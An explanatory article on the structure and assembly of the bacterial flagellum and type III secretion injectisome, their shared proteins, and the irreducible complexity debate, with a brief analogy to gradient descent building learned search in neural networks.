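# The Bacterial Flagellum, Type III Secretion Systems and the Co-option Reply to Irreducible Complexity

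## The flagellum, the injectisome and the question they raise

The bacterial flagellum is a long, thin filament that many bacteria rotate to swim. A motor at its base, set into the cell's envelope, turns several hundred times a second. Wolchover (2026) writes in *What Physical ‘Life Force’ Turns Biology’s Wheels?* that this moves the bacterium ten or more body lengths per second. One flagellum contains about 30 different proteins, some in a handful of copies and one in tens of thousands, according to Nakamura and Minamino (2024) in *Structure and Dynamics of the Bacterial Flagellar Motor Complex*. *The ancient E-ring in bacterial flagellar motors* reports that more than 50 genes help build and regulate the flagellum.

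Critics of evolutionary theory use the flagellum as their standard example of irreducible complexity, the property of a system that loses its function when any one of its parts is missing. They argue that no series of small, separately useful changes could have produced it. Biologists usually answer by pointing to the injectisome, a bacterial machine that has a very similar base but no motor or propeller, and that delivers bacterial proteins into the cells of animals, plants and other hosts. People still disagree about what the resemblance proves. In a parallel dispute about artificial neural networks, some people argue that training cannot produce certain kinds of internal machinery.

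### The flagellum from the inside out

Biologists know the flagellum best from *Salmonella* and *Escherichia coli*. These bacteria have an inner membrane around the cell's contents (the cytoplasm), an outer membrane, and a thin, stiff wall of peptidoglycan between the two. They maintain a difference in charge and proton concentration across the inner membrane. This difference, called the proton motive force, stores energy that is released when protons flow back into the cell. The flagellum uses that energy both to turn and to export proteins.

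The export apparatus, at the centre of the base, passes proteins out of the cell. Its core is a narrow gate of five copies of the protein FliP, four of FliQ and one of FliR, wound into a short helix. A single FlhB wraps around the lower end of the gate, and nine copies of FlhA form a ring underneath. A complex of FliH, FliI and FliJ hangs below in the cytoplasm. FliI is an ATPase, an enzyme that splits ATP, the cell's common fuel. It seems to help deliver and unfold the cargo, while the proton motive force supplies most of the energy for export. Halte and Erhardt (2021) note in *Protein Export via the Type III Secretion System of the Bacterial Flagellum* that mutants without FliH and FliI still grow a few filaments. The channel is only about 2 nanometres wide, so proteins must pass through it at least partly unfolded.

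How protons open the gate was unclear until recently, because FlhA fell off whenever researchers purified the base. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Structure of the proton-powered secretion motor*, used gentler conditions and obtained a structure of the whole apparatus in place. The nine FlhA proteins form a funnel, each with a buried path along which protons could pass, and part of FlhB threads through the funnel and plugs it at rest. The researchers propose that proton flow shifts the FlhA ring, which pulls on FlhB and so opens the gate. Mutations along the proton path do stop the bacteria from swimming, but the structures are static and show the gate closed, so the motion is still an inference.

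The MS-ring, made up of 34 copies of FliF, surrounds the gate in the inner membrane. The C-ring, made up of FliG, FliM and FliN, sits beneath it, and the two rings together form the rotor. When a signalling protein binds to the C-ring, the motor switches from counterclockwise to clockwise. When all of a cell's motors turn counterclockwise, its filaments form a bundle and the cell swims straight. A switch to clockwise breaks up the bundle, and the cell tumbles and then sets off in a new direction. The C-ring also helps with export, because the ATPase complex docks on it. Without a C-ring, assembly stops at the inner membrane.

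About a dozen stator units, the ion-driven protein complexes that turn the rotor, surround it. Each unit has five MotA proteins in a ring around two MotB proteins. MotB anchors the unit to the peptidoglycan wall so that it isn't dragged around with the rotor. In the current model, protons passing through the unit turn the MotA ring around the MotB pair like a wheel on an axle, and the ring engages the FliG proteins at the edge of the rotor. By Nakamura and Minamino's figures, the 34 FliG subunits lie about 4.2 nanometres apart, and a fifth of a turn of the MotA ring moves its rim about 4.6 nanometres, close to one rotor step. These distances fit the model well, though *Chemotaxis and Related Signaling Systems in Vibrio cholerae*, a 2025 review, notes that nobody had yet directly observed the ring turning. Stator units join and leave while the motor runs, and a heavier load recruits more of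 them.

The rod, a stiff drive shaft made of five proteins, carries the rotation outward. Its first subunits sit directly on top of the export gate, so the gate is both the rod's foundation and the hole through which its parts pass. The rod runs through two joined rings, the P-ring in the cell wall and the L-ring in the outer membrane, which act as a bushing, a smooth sleeve in which the shaft can spin. The hook, outside the cell, is a tube some 55 nanometres long, made of about 120 copies of one protein, FlgE. It bends easily but resists twisting, so it works as a universal joint between the shaft and the propeller. Eleven copies each of two junction proteins connect the hook to the filament, a helical tube of up to 30,000 copies of flagellin that grows to around 15 micrometres. Five copies of FliD cap the end of the filament.

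### Why the flagellum exports its own outer parts

A cell makes all its proteins inside itself. It can supply the parts of the flagellum in or near the membranes through general export routes, which insert some proteins into the membrane and send others across. *Twists and turns*, a review of forty years of work on bacterial swimming, assigns the core inner-membrane proteins and the outer-membrane ring to those routes. The rod, hook and filament are harder to supply because they grow at their far end. In a long filament, that end is several cell lengths from where flagellin is made, with no obvious source of energy nearby. Flagellin released into the water would be lost, as it is in mutants that lack the junction proteins or the cap. Instead, each subunit travels through a channel in the middle of the growing structure to the one place where it can attach.

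The amount of protein to be exported also matters. Halte and Erhardt put the rate of the flagellar export apparatus at several thousand amino acids per second, compared with a few dozen for the general system. A filament of 20,000 flagellins contains about ten million amino acids, which a single general channel would take days to export.

Assembly starts with the export gate, though older accounts began with the MS-ring. FliP and FliR come together first, with the help of a protein that does not stay in the finished machine, then FliQ joins, then FlhB. It is still unsettled whether the FlhA ring or the MS-ring is completed first. Halte and Erhardt describe the MS-ring forming around a gate that already has its FlhA ring, while the structure from Johnson and colleagues suggests that the FlhA ring closes properly only beneath a gate already inside the MS-ring. The C-ring and the ATPase complex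 follow, and export can begin.

The first exported proteins form the rod, under a temporary cap that also cuts a hole in the peptidoglycan wall. The P- and L-rings, which arrive by the general route, assemble around the rod. A new cap then replaces the rod's cap, and the hook grows beneath it. From time to time the apparatus exports a ruler protein, FliK, instead of a hook subunit. Once the hook is about 55 nanometres long, the tail of a passing FliK stays near FlhB long enough to change FlhB's shape, and the apparatus then exports filament parts instead of hook parts. Mutants without FliK grow hooks of abnormal length and no filament. The same switch allows the export of FlgM, a protein that had kept the flagellin gene off, so mass production of flagellin begins only when the hook is finished.

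How flagellin then reaches the tip has been a matter of dispute. Evans, Hughes and Fraser (2014), in *Building a flagellum outside the bacterial cell*, argued that subunits link head to tail in the channel and that folding at the tip pulls the whole chain outward, which would explain an earlier measurement of growth at a constant rate. Renault, Abraham and colleagues (2017), in *Bacterial flagella grow through an injection-diffusion mechanism*, measured again, staining successive stretches of the same filaments in different colours. Growth began at about 100 nanometres a minute and fell to about 20 as the filaments lengthened. The rate fitted the form

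a / (b + L),

where L is the length of the filament and a and b are constants. A short filament therefore grows at a nearly steady rate, and a long one at a rate that falls off roughly as 1/L. One would expect this if the export apparatus pushes subunits in at the base and they then diffuse outward in single file. Renault and colleagues also showed, by simulating breakages in their own data, that a high share of broken filaments could have hidden the slowdown from earlier observers. On this evidence the chain is unnecessary, and the machine at the base does the work of building a structure many times its own size.

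### The injectisome

*Salmonella*, *Yersinia*, *Shigella* and many bacteria that infect plants carry injectisomes, and so do some bacteria that live with their hosts to mutual benefit. Laboratories studying different species named the injectisome's proteins differently, but a unified scheme now gives them the prefix Sct.

The innermost part of the injectisome is a cage in the cytoplasm. In *Virulence-associated type III secretion systems in Gram-negative bacteria*, Pais, Kim and Wagner (2023) describe six pods of SctK and SctQ that hang from the base, with spokes of SctL running inward to an ATPase, SctN. A stalk, SctO, connects the ATPase to the export apparatus above it. The pods are where the flagellum has its continuous C-ring, but none of these parts rotates. The export apparatus consists of five copies of SctR, four of SctS, one each of SctT and SctU, and nine of SctV, the same numbers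 as their flagellar counterparts. Two nested rings in the inner membrane, SctJ and SctD, surround it, and a ring of SctC sits above them in the outer membrane. SctC belongs to the secretins, a family of proteins that form large pores.

The injectisome has a short adapter of six SctI proteins and a straight, hollow needle of SctF in place of the flagellum's rod, hook and filament. The needle is about 50 nanometres long in many species and carries a tip complex. When the bacterium touches a host cell, two more proteins form a pore in the host's membrane. Bacterial proteins called effectors then pass into the cell and alter how it behaves.

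The injectisome is assembled in much the same way as the flagellum. The cell's general machinery puts the export apparatus and the membrane rings in place. *Continuous exchange of an inner-membrane ring component is required for assembly* reports that the two form in parallel, after which the apparatus still has to get inside the rings. The cytoplasmic parts then dock, and the machine begins to export its own adapter and needle. A ruler protein, SctP, limits the needle's length and acts on SctU to switch the machine to the next class of cargo, just as FliK acts on FlhB. The machine then exports the tip and pore proteins, and finally the effectors. A complete injectisome takes about half an hour to assemble.

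For some time it was unclear whether effectors travel through the needle. The needle could have been only a sensor for host contact, with effectors crossing by another route. *Substrate-engaged type III secretion system structures reveal gating mechanism* removed most of the doubt in 2021. The researchers jammed an effector inside *Salmonella* needle complexes and traced it, unfolded, along the whole path from the cytoplasmic side into the needle.

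### The parts in common

The most useful count comes from *The Non-Flagellar Type III Secretion System Evolved from the Bacterial Flagellum* (Abby and Rocha, 2012), which searched more than a thousand genomes for both machines. Injectisomes studied in the laboratory contain 15 to 25 proteins. Nine of these occur in every injectisome and another four in most. Of these 13 proteins, nine have clear homologs in the flagellum.

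| Injectisome | Flagellum | Role in both machines |
|---|---|---|
| SctR | FliP | Export gate |
| SctS | FliQ | Export gate |
| SctT | FliR | Export gate |
| SctU | FlhB | Lower end of the gate; switches between classes of cargo |
| SctV | FlhA | Ring of nine below the gate; receives cargo |
| SctN | FliI | ATPase |
| SctL | FliH | Links the ATPase to the structure around it |
| SctJ | FliF | Ring in the inner membrane |
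| SctQ | FliM and FliN | Ring or pods in the cytoplasm |

Seven of the nine belong to the export apparatus and its ATPase complex, and the other two immediately surround it. The stator has no counterpart in the injectisome. Of the remaining four of the 13 proteins, SctP and SctF have flagellar counterparts in function and structure, but their sequences are too different to show clearly whether they are homologous. The needle protein SctF may be homologous. Erhardt, Namba and Hughes (2010), in *Bacterial Nanomachines*, point out that it folds into the same pair of helices as the innermost part of flagellin, and that needle, hook and filament all have about 5.6 subunits per turn. SctD may also have a partial match in a region of FliF that *Structural modeling of the flagellum MS ring protein FliF* places at the same position and assigns the same type of fold. SctC has no counterpart, because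 the flagellum's outer-membrane ring is made of an unrelated protein.

Homologs are genes, proteins or systems that descend from a common ancestor. Biologists infer homology when sequences or folded shapes are too similar to be explained by chance or a shared function. A shared function alone does not establish homology. FliE and SctI both connect the gate to the tube above it, yet *Genetic Analysis of the Salmonella FliE Protein* finds no homology between their amino acid sequences, and suggests that the different demands of a spinning shaft and a static needle may be the reason. The case for common ancestry is strong for the nine pairs in the table, but it does not establish whether the flagellum or the injectisome is older, since an ancestral flagellum, an ancestral injectisome or some third system could have given rise to the same nine pairs.

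Co-option, which biologists also call exaptation, is the recruitment of an existing part for a new function. Secretins, for example, are a family of proteins that form outer-membrane pores in several other bacterial machines, including pili, the hair-like fibres on many cells. Abby and Rocha conclude that injectisomes acquired their secretins from such machines on at least three separate occasions. The secretins already formed pores in those machines and kept that role in the injectisome.

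### Small steps and later benefits

Co-option matters because natural selection cannot favour a change for benefits that will arrive only after further changes. A heritable change spreads by selection when its carriers leave more offspring than others do in their current conditions. Suppose a benefit requires two new parts, A and B, and either one alone is a slight burden. A bacterium with neither part has an average of 1 offspring, one with A alone has 1 − c, and one with both has 1 + s. While B is absent and A-carriers are rare, their share of the population is multiplied by about 1 − c in each generation. If c is one per cent, little more than a third of that share is left after a hundred generations. The eventual gain, s, does not affect this decline, however large it is.

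Parts like A and B are jointly required, meaning that they give a particular benefit only when all of them are present. If A is harmless on its own, chance may preserve or even spread it, but selection does not favor it. The parts of a flagellum can be a considerable burden to make, since flagellin makes up a significant fraction of the cell's protein. But if A already does something else that is useful, its carriers have an advantage, and A can be common long before B appears.

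Artificial neural networks acquire their abilities through a different stepwise process, a form of training called gradient descent. A network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Each step of gradient descent changes all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the network's error. If w is the weights and E(w) is the error on the training examples, each step replaces w with w − η∇E(w), where the gradient ∇E(w) is the slope of the error with respect to every weight and η is a small step size. Selection sorts variants that arise without regard to their usefulness, whereas gradient descent calculates a direction for all the weights at once. But it calculates that direction from the current weights, so it does not favor a change on the grounds that it would reduce the error after other changes.

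A learned search is a procedure, acquired through training, that generates options, evaluates them against a goal and selects one. A network that came to compare candidate chess moves purely through training would have a learned search, unlike a chess program whose programmers wrote the procedure by hand. The generator and the evaluator each seem to be of little use without the other, which is why some people doubt that gradient descent could assemble the two.

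Flagella and learned search both raise the question of whether a process of small improvements can build a system whose parts work only together. A system is reachable if a given stepwise process can produce it from a given start in realistic time. The two processes are very different. Natural selection started from populations of ancient bacteria, while gradient descent usually starts from a network with random weights.

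## What irreducible complexity means and what is inferred from it

Michael Behe, a biochemist at Lehigh University, brought irreducible complexity into public debate with his book *Darwin's Black Box* (1996). Behe accepts that living things share ancestors and that natural selection happens, but he disputes that selection, working on small changes, can account for the most complex structures in the cell. Darwin had conceded that his theory would fail if any organ could not possibly have formed through numerous slight modifications. Behe offered several molecular candidates, including the bacterial flagellum and the protein cascade that clots blood. He concluded that an intelligent agent had planned them, a position known as intelligent design.

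### The definition and its repairs

Behe (1996) defined an irreducibly complex system as a single system of several "well-matched, interacting parts" that contribute to a basic function, and which effectively stops working if any one of them is removed. His example is a household mousetrap, which can't kill mice if any of its five parts is missing. The philosopher Paul Draper (2002) describes these parts in *Irreducible Complexity and Darwinian Gradualism*. A platform anchors the others, a spring drives a hammer, a holding bar keeps the hammer cocked, and a catch secures the bar until a mouse's foot disturbs it.

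Behe uses "function" to mean what the system itself does. In *Reply to My Critics*, Behe (2001) gives the flagellum's function as rotary propulsion, so whether a cell can live without swimming doesn't affect the definition. "Well-matched" excludes systems whose ingredients are all necessary but not fitted to one another. In *Reply to Shanks & Joplin*, Behe rejected two critics' example on this ground, a chemical reaction whose characteristic behaviour fails if any ingredient is missing. According to National Geographic's *The Blind Locksmith Continued*, he later rejected a hormone receptor and the molecule that binds to it because the systems in his book contain several active proteins, while this one contained a single protein and its partner. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on how many parts it has and how closely they fit, which are matters of degree.

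The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr objected that small improvements can easily produce such systems. Suppose part A does a job badly and part B, added later, helps it. If A then changes so that it depends on B, the system needs both parts, although every step was an improvement. Behe answered that he had never meant to include cases in which one part could do the job alone. He meant systems that need several parts because of how they work, as a lever needs a fulcrum, and he proposed adding to the definition that the system be "necessarily" composed of several parts. The flagellum still qualifies, on the ground that anything that swims by paddling needs at least a paddle, a rotor and a motor. This answers Orr's example, since no single part of a flagellum propels a cell even feebly. But it shows only that three roles are necessary, not that all of the roughly 30 proteins filling them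 are.

Behe conceded a more serious defect in the same article. Another critic, the philosopher Robert Pennock, had imagined a precise chronometer that loses a part and still works as a simpler watch. Behe thought this beside the point because evolution first has to bring the parts together, whereas Pennock's example starts with a finished clock. But he saw that his own definition had the same fault, since it also concerns removing parts from a working system. He called this an "asymmetry" between the definition and the task facing natural selection, and hoped to repair it in later work.

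In an online reply to critics from about the same time, Behe proposed an alternative definition that applies to evolutionary pathways instead of machines. By this definition, a pathway is irreducibly complex if it contains at least one unselected step, meaning a necessary mutation that selection does not favour when it occurs. The degree of irreducible complexity is the number of such steps. The number matters because the probabilities multiply: if a particular mutation occurs in one cell division in a billion, two such mutations occur together in one division in 10¹⁸, and three in one in 10²⁷. These figures overstate the difficulty, since a harmless first mutation can persist by chance until the second arrives, but every further unselected step still makes the outcome rarer.

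This alternative is useful because it concerns history, which is the subject of the dispute, but researchers can't tell whether the flagellum has the property by taking one apart. They would have to know the route by which it evolved, or show that every possible route includes unselected steps, which is very nearly the conclusion Behe wanted to reach.

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who also defends intelligent design, kept the definition focused on the machine itself in *No Free Lunch* (2002). In his version, a system may have dispensable parts as long as it has an irreducible core, a set of well-matched parts that are each indispensable to the basic function. Behe had already begun to allow for dispensable parts. As Draper recounts, a biochemist pointed out that some bacteria swim with 33 flagellar proteins, fewer than the forty or more that Behe had called necessary.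 Behe replied that a car also has parts it can run without, such as the radio.

Dembski adds that the division into parts must not be arbitrary. Otherwise one could divide a cell into its membrane and its contents and call the pair irreducibly complex. He also calls the basic function "therefore original", which is ambiguous. The phrase is harmless if it means the function the system had before a part was removed, but if it means the function the system's ancestors had, the definition assumes that the function never changed, which no critic would grant.

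### From a broken machine to its history

With F standing for the system's function, the argument from irreducible complexity runs as follows:

1. The system needs all of its parts to perform F.
2. So no precursor that lacked one of the parts performed F.
3. So natural selection never favoured such a precursor for performing F.
4. Indirect routes, through precursors with other functions, are too improbable.
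5. So stepwise evolution did not build the system.

The first three lines concern what Behe calls direct routes, in which a system gets better at one function while keeping the same mechanism. On an indirect route, either the function or the mechanism changes. Dembski makes this limit explicit in *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*, where he says that the function in Behe's definition "always stays put".

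Researchers test whether the flagellum needs all its parts by deleting genes one at a time. Even if it does need them all, a precursor with a part missing might still have been able to swim. For a system with n parts, the tests examine n versions of the finished system, each missing one part. The historical precursor may have been none of these. It may have had an extra part that later disappeared, or earlier forms of the same parts, and it belonged to a cell that differed from any living one. John McGowan (2000) makes much the same point in *System-Level Genetic Codes*, although he considers irreducible complexity a real difficulty for standard evolutionary theory. It is usually easy to show that a system breaks when it loses a part, but proving that it had no working precursor would require searching through all the possible precursors.

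Draper gives a simple example of a direct route that Behe overlooks. At first, component Z performs function F, but not very well. A is added and improves the performance, and then B improves it further. Z is later lost, perhaps because A and B work better without it or because the cell saves energy by not making it. The remaining two-part system fails if it loses either part, even though F was performed at every stage. Behe might object that Z alone can't have worked by the same mechanism as A and B together, so the route was indirect after all. Draper replies that Z could consist of two parts that already work by that mechanism and disappear one after the other.

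He also finds working precursors for the mousetrap. A trap with no catch can still kill the occasional mouse if its holding bar is bent so that it only just holds the hammer, because the slightest movement then releases it. Here an earlier form of one part makes another part unnecessary. The surroundings can also make parts unnecessary. If people had once fed mice by hand, and the mice had grown bold, a trap with neither catch nor holding bar would have worked, since someone could hold back the hammer and let go when a mouse arrived.

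Draper says these are possibilities in principle, and he gives no biological example. They are enough to invalidate the step from the first line to the second, because Behe had presented that step as true by definition. The University of Utah's teaching page *Irreducible Complexity* reaches a similar conclusion. Organs that could not have evolved by small steps are conceivable, but one cannot identify them by showing that a change to any single component does harm, since people once argued this way about the eye, and eyes did evolve.

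The third line holds if the second does, because selection can't favour a precursor for an ability the precursor lacks. Draper notes that such a precursor might still survive if it happened to arise in an organism that was the fittest for other reasons.

### The routes that remain open

In *A Classification of Possible Routes of Darwinian Evolution* (2000), Richard Thornhill and David Ussery call a component "functionally indivisible" if at least one possible alteration to it would make the whole structure useless. They had in mind Behe's contention that the parts of molecular machines are single molecules, which either work or fail, whereas an organ such as the eye can improve by degrees.

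| Route | What happens | Example | Can it produce an irreducibly complex system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial direct evolution | Change along a single axis | A lengthening giraffe neck | No |
| Parallel direct evolution | Several parts change together, a little at a time | The retina and the cup-shaped eye around it | Yes, but not from functionally indivisible parts |
| Elimination of redundancy | A part that once shared the work disappears | The mammalian jaw joint, after ancestors that had two joints on each side | Yes |
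| Adoption from another function | Existing parts take on a new job | Feathers, which may first have served as insulation | Yes |

Under this classification, Behe's definition excludes serial direct evolution, as well as parallel direct evolution where the parts are functionally indivisible. It leaves the other two routes open, even for machines made of single molecules. The idea of an indivisible part is imprecise, because almost any part, including a giraffe's neck, could be altered in some way that would ruin the whole. But this imprecision affects only which cases of parallel direct evolution are excluded, not the two other routes.

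Nicholas Matzke's *Evolution in (Brownian) space* (2003) groups the first three routes as improvements of an existing function and classes adoption as a change of function. This grouping shows a gap in Behe's argument. Elimination of redundancy, the route that Draper's Z, A and B follow, keeps the same function throughout and can keep the same mechanism, so it is direct on Behe's own terms. The premise that indirect routes are improbable therefore doesn't apply to it. Behe would need a further premise, that direct routes on which parts disappear or change are also improbable. Draper thinks this would be Behe's most promising reply, but that Behe would have to argue for it.

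### How improbable are indirect routes?

A list of possible indirect routes does not show how probable they are, and Behe had never claimed that such routes were impossible. He wrote in 1996 that one could not definitively rule them out, but that their likelihood "drops precipitously" as a system becomes more complex. In 2001 he called the essence of the argument "probabilistic rather than definitional". If so, the argument depends almost entirely on the premise that indirect routes are too improbable, and the definition of irreducible complexity does little to support that premise.

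The mammalian ear shows that the definition of irreducible complexity doesn't rule out evolution by an indirect route. Three small bones carry sound from the eardrum to the inner ear, and according to the cell biologist Kenneth Miller, hearing fails if any of them is missing. Fossils show how two of these bones moved there from the rear of the reptilian jaw. Miller presented this as a refutation of Behe. Draper disagrees, because Behe admits that such things can happen and bases his case against indirect routes on the large number of parts in the systems he discusses. Miller's system has only five, counting the eardrum and the membrane at the other end. A defender of Behe still has to show what makes the flagellum different from the ear.

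Behe's doubts about co-option have considerable support. Orr, one of his sharpest critics, also dismissed the idea that evolution recruits ready-made parts wholesale. *Intelligent Design versus Evolution* quotes Orr's comparison: one might as well hope that half a car's transmission "will suddenly help out in the airbag department". McGowan explains that recruitment should be rare because each protein in a molecular machine has binding surfaces that fit only a few partners, so parts combined at random from different machines will almost always fail to fit. Behe's own illustration is a mousetrap made from things lying about in a garage: a Popsicle stick for the platform, a clock spring, a crowbar for the hammer, a darning needle for the holding bar and a bottle cap for the catch. Each object already has a use, but all of them would need extensive alteration before they could catch a mouse,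 and they would be useless as a trap while they were being altered.

The same idea underlies a common reply to those who cite the secretion system. *Responding to Criticisms of Irreducible Complexity of the Bacterial Flagellum*, a defence of intelligent design, argues that Behe's test concerns the stepwise building of the whole machine, and that showing a part has another use doesn't meet it. A nut from a car engine may fit a wheel, but that doesn't explain the engine. The article quotes Dembski's demand for a complete evolutionary path, not merely "a possible oasis along the way".

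Together, these points make a stronger argument than the one from the definition. A flagellum needs many parts that fit one another closely, and parts that evolved for other purposes would seldom fit. Each adjustment needed before the assembly does anything useful is an unselected step, and the odds against a run of such steps multiply. An earlier use for each part would explain why the part existed, but would not make the adjustments any likelier. *Advances in biology discredit argument that cooption can explain irreducible complexity* (2018) makes a similar argument, citing findings about the flagellum's assembly and calculations of how long new proteins take to arise.

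Behe (2021), in *The Argument from Biological Complexity*, is more explicit than before that the argument is an induction from experience. Wherever people know how a sufficiently complex, purposeful arrangement of lifeless parts came about, he argues, they find an intelligent agent among its causes, and the more parts there are and the more closely they fit, the more confidently we can infer one. The argument cannot deductively rule out every rival explanation, and new evidence could overturn it. Twenty years earlier, Behe had described an experiment that could provide such evidence, which was to grow bacteria without a flagellum for ten thousand generations under conditions that favor movement and see whether a flagellum or anything equally complex appears. A positive result would refute him, but we would learn little from a negative one, since ten thousand generations take only a few years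 in a laboratory and bacteria have had billions of years.

How far the number of parts lowers the odds depends on what happens between the steps. The chance that evolution reaches the system by one route or another is

P = Σᵣ (pᵣ₁ × pᵣ₂ × … × pᵣₘ),

where the sum runs over all the separate routes, m is the number of steps on route r, and each p is the chance that a step occurs, in the time available, once the earlier ones have occurred. If the intermediate stages are useless, most of these factors are tiny and a long route is hopeless. If each stage has some use, selection can make it common before the next mutation is due, and the factors need not be small. Forty parts acquired one at a time, each useful on arrival, may be likelier than three that have to arrive together. Nor is it enough to show that one route is improbable, or one kind of route, because P is the total over all of them.

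Draper finds Behe's case most incomplete on this last point. Behe discusses only one kind of indirect route at any length, in which separate parts evolve for separate purposes and then unite. He rejects it because the parts of his systems fit so precisely, as the garage mousetrap is meant to show. Draper replies that parts might work together crudely at first and come to fit later, as selection improved the result. To rule this out, Behe needs his systems to have what Draper calls irreducible specificity, meaning that they would not work at all with a looser fit. Irreducible specificity is also a matter of degree. Draper suspects that Behe's molecular systems have enough of it to make a union of separate parts unlikely, though he says he lacks the scientific expertise to be confident.

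But Draper describes another route that precise fit does not exclude. The system S, which performs F, may have evolved from a precursor S* that had many of the same parts but performed a different function, F*. The shared parts may have been merely helpful for F*, and a loose fit may have been good enough. They could then have accumulated and improved one by one, on a direct route, because they helped with F*. When one or two further parts turned S* into S, parts and fits that had been optional for F* became essential for F. The garage comparison doesn't cover this possibility, because the crowbar and the darning needle had never worked together. Behe raises some specific objections, for instance that certain parts of the cell's internal transport system would do harm on their own, but Draper judges that these don't exclude a precursor in which the parts already worked together.

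Draper also objects that Behe shows his systems are very complex and contain some jointly required parts, but not that they contain a great many such parts. Behe argues that the cilium, the beating hair found on many animal cells, needs three kinds of part and says it very likely needs many others. On this evidence, an indirect route could have produced a small working system, and a direct route could then have added the other parts because they improved performance. To rule this out, Behe would have to show that even the smallest working version has too many parts, or parts too exactly fitted, for an indirect route to have produced it. He would also need arguments against routes in which the mechanism changed while the function stayed the same.

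Dembski can fairly demand a complete path from anyone who claims to know how the flagellum evolved, but Draper makes no such claim. Behe claims that the routes are too improbable, and a critic can reject that premise without knowing the true history. Behe's remaining argument is that he found almost nothing in the scientific literature on how these systems arose, and in 2001 he could quote several hostile reviewers who admitted as much. Draper gives this gap some weight, but not much, because biochemistry was a young discipline that had spent most of its effort on how such systems work. The many cases in which gradual evolution does explain a structure also count at least as much against Behe's conclusion. Draper would be more impressed if biologists put much more work into the question of origins and still made no progress.

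## Whether every part is needed, and how parts become necessary

The argument from irreducible complexity begins with the premise that a flagellum needs all of its parts. Biologists test this by deleting genes, and the answer depends on what they mean by "needs". A cell may need a protein to build a flagellum, or only to turn one. The results also differ between species. A protein that one bacterium needs to swim may make little difference to another and be missing from a third.

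### Deleting one gene at a time

The best-known description of such experiments comes from *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, a 2005 Pennsylvania court case over a school board's policy of introducing pupils to intelligent design. Scott Minnich, a University of Idaho microbiologist who works on flagella, testified for the board. According to the transcript in the TalkOrigins Archive, he showed the court a dish of soft agar, a jelly that bacteria can swim through. His laboratory had dabbed *Yersinia enterocolitica*, a gut pathogen, onto several spots. Over about twelve hours the normal cells spread outwards, while cells with a disrupted gene for a rod protein or a mutation in the hook stayed where they were. Each mutant swam again once the researchers gave it a working copy of the affected gene, which confirmed that they had damaged only one part. Minnich testified that the same held for "all 35 components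 of the flagellum", and concluded that the flagellum is irreducibly complex by definition.

There is little reason to doubt the results for the rod and the hook, but the claim about all 35 components is weaker than it sounds because of how researchers find the components. As Minnich explained, they damage genes at random, pick out the cells that swim badly or not at all, and identify the genes responsible. This method finds the parts whose loss visibly impairs swimming and tends to miss the others. Some researchers instead looked for mutants of *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning, that were worse at invading cells or infecting mice. *The ancient E-ring in bacterial flagellar motors* reports that they found a flagellar gene whose loss made no difference to swimming in soft agar.

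Minnich also argued from the method geneticists use to work out how a molecular machine fits together, which is to break it one part at a time. He said they would know very little about these machines if the machines were not irreducibly complex. But the method works whenever losing a part noticeably damages the machine as it is today, even if that part was once optional.

### Building a flagellum and turning one

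A soft agar test shows whether cells spread, but not why they fail to. Minnich's rod and hook mutants can't swim because they can't finish building the flagellum. The hook grows from the rod and the filament grows from the hook, so neither mutant forms the filament that would propel it.

Other mutants have a flagellum that doesn't turn. Some of the clearest cases involve the E-ring, a small ring around the MS-ring that many bacteria have, made of copies of a single protein. Microscopists found it in *Caulobacter crescentus* in 1979 and named it the "extra ring" because *E. coli* has nothing like it. In the soil bacterium *Sinorhizobium meliloti* and in *Cereibacter sphaeroides*, deleting the gene for this protein produces cells that have flagella but can't swim. Researchers suspect that in *C. sphaeroides* the stator units fail to join the motor or fail to work. *Borrelia burgdorferi*, the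 spirochaete that causes Lyme disease, has flagella inside its cell envelope. Without the E-ring protein, it still makes flagella, but it loses all 16 stator units and a large collar around the motor, and it can't move.

In these bacteria, the E-ring protein is necessary for rotation but not for growing a filament. The export ATPase, FliI, is harder to classify. Experiments on *Salmonella* in 2008 showed that some protein export continues without it, which is why mutants lacking FliH and FliI can still grow a few filaments. The ATPase is therefore not strictly necessary for assembly, though a cell without it builds far fewer flagella than normal. Behe's definition requires that the system "effectively" stop working when a part is removed, and it is arguable whether growing only a few filaments meets that condition.

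In *Salmonella*, FliO temporarily helps assembly by bringing FliP and FliR together at the start. A cell may need FliO to build a flagellum, but nobody could test this by removing FliO from a completed flagellum, because it is no longer there. The number of necessary genes can therefore exceed the number of necessary parts.

### Parts that some species lack

FliO also shows how hard it can be to establish that a species lacks a part. Early surveys suggested that it was scattered among flagellated bacteria and missing from many, which made it look optional. Andrianova, Dobbins and colleagues (2025), in *FliO is an evolutionarily conserved yet diversified core component*, repeated the search in 30,238 genomes from 131 phyla, the broadest divisions of bacteria. They treated a species as flagellated if it had FliP, FliQ and FliR. With standard search settings, one widely used statistical profile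 of FliO detected it in 89 per cent of those genomes, and another in only 76 per cent.

FliO is easy to miss because its sequence changes quickly. The versions in *E. coli* and *Bacillus subtilis* match at fewer than 30 per cent of the positions that can be compared, whereas the two versions of FliP match at more than half. A simple search with the *B. subtilis* sequence missed FliO even in close relatives. Andrianova and colleagues looked at the genes next to *fliP*, where *fliO* usually sits. Many genomes that seemed to lack FliO had an unidentified gene in that place, and more sensitive comparisons showed that it was *fliO*. The team then relaxed the search settings, removed false matches, and found FliO in 11,705 genomes, or 95 per cent of those with the three gate proteins.

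This result partly supports Behe's side, since a protein that had looked dispensable turned out to be nearly universal. Other supposed absences may also be failures of detection. But some losses look real. FliO is missing from all 52 flagellated genomes in the family Arcobacteraceae and from scattered members of another large group. Some bacteria have two sets of flagellar genes, one for a flagellum at the end of the cell and one for flagella along its sides, and the set for the side flagella often lacks FliO.

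The E-ring protein has a more uneven distribution. It has diverged so far that it went under three names, and only its folded shape revealed that the three were homologs. A search based on shape found it in 66 per cent of 1,365 flagellated species. Most of the species without it are beta- and gamma-proteobacteria, two related groups. *The ancient E-ring in bacterial flagellar motors* infers that their common ancestor lost the gene once, because separate gains in many other lineages would require far more events. The protein also occurs on both sides of the deepest split in the bacterial family tree, so the last bacterial common ancestor probably had it. *E. coli* is a gamma-proteobacterium but obtained its flagellar genes from an ancient beta-proteobacterium, so it received a flagellum that had already lost its E-ring.

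Deletions of these two proteins have very different effects in different bacteria:

| Protein | Species | Effect of deleting the gene |
|---|---|---|
| FliO | *Salmonella* and *Helicobacter pylori* | Severe loss of flagella and of swimming |
| FliO | *Campylobacter jejuni* | Over 90 per cent of cells still have a flagellum; swimming falls by about a third |
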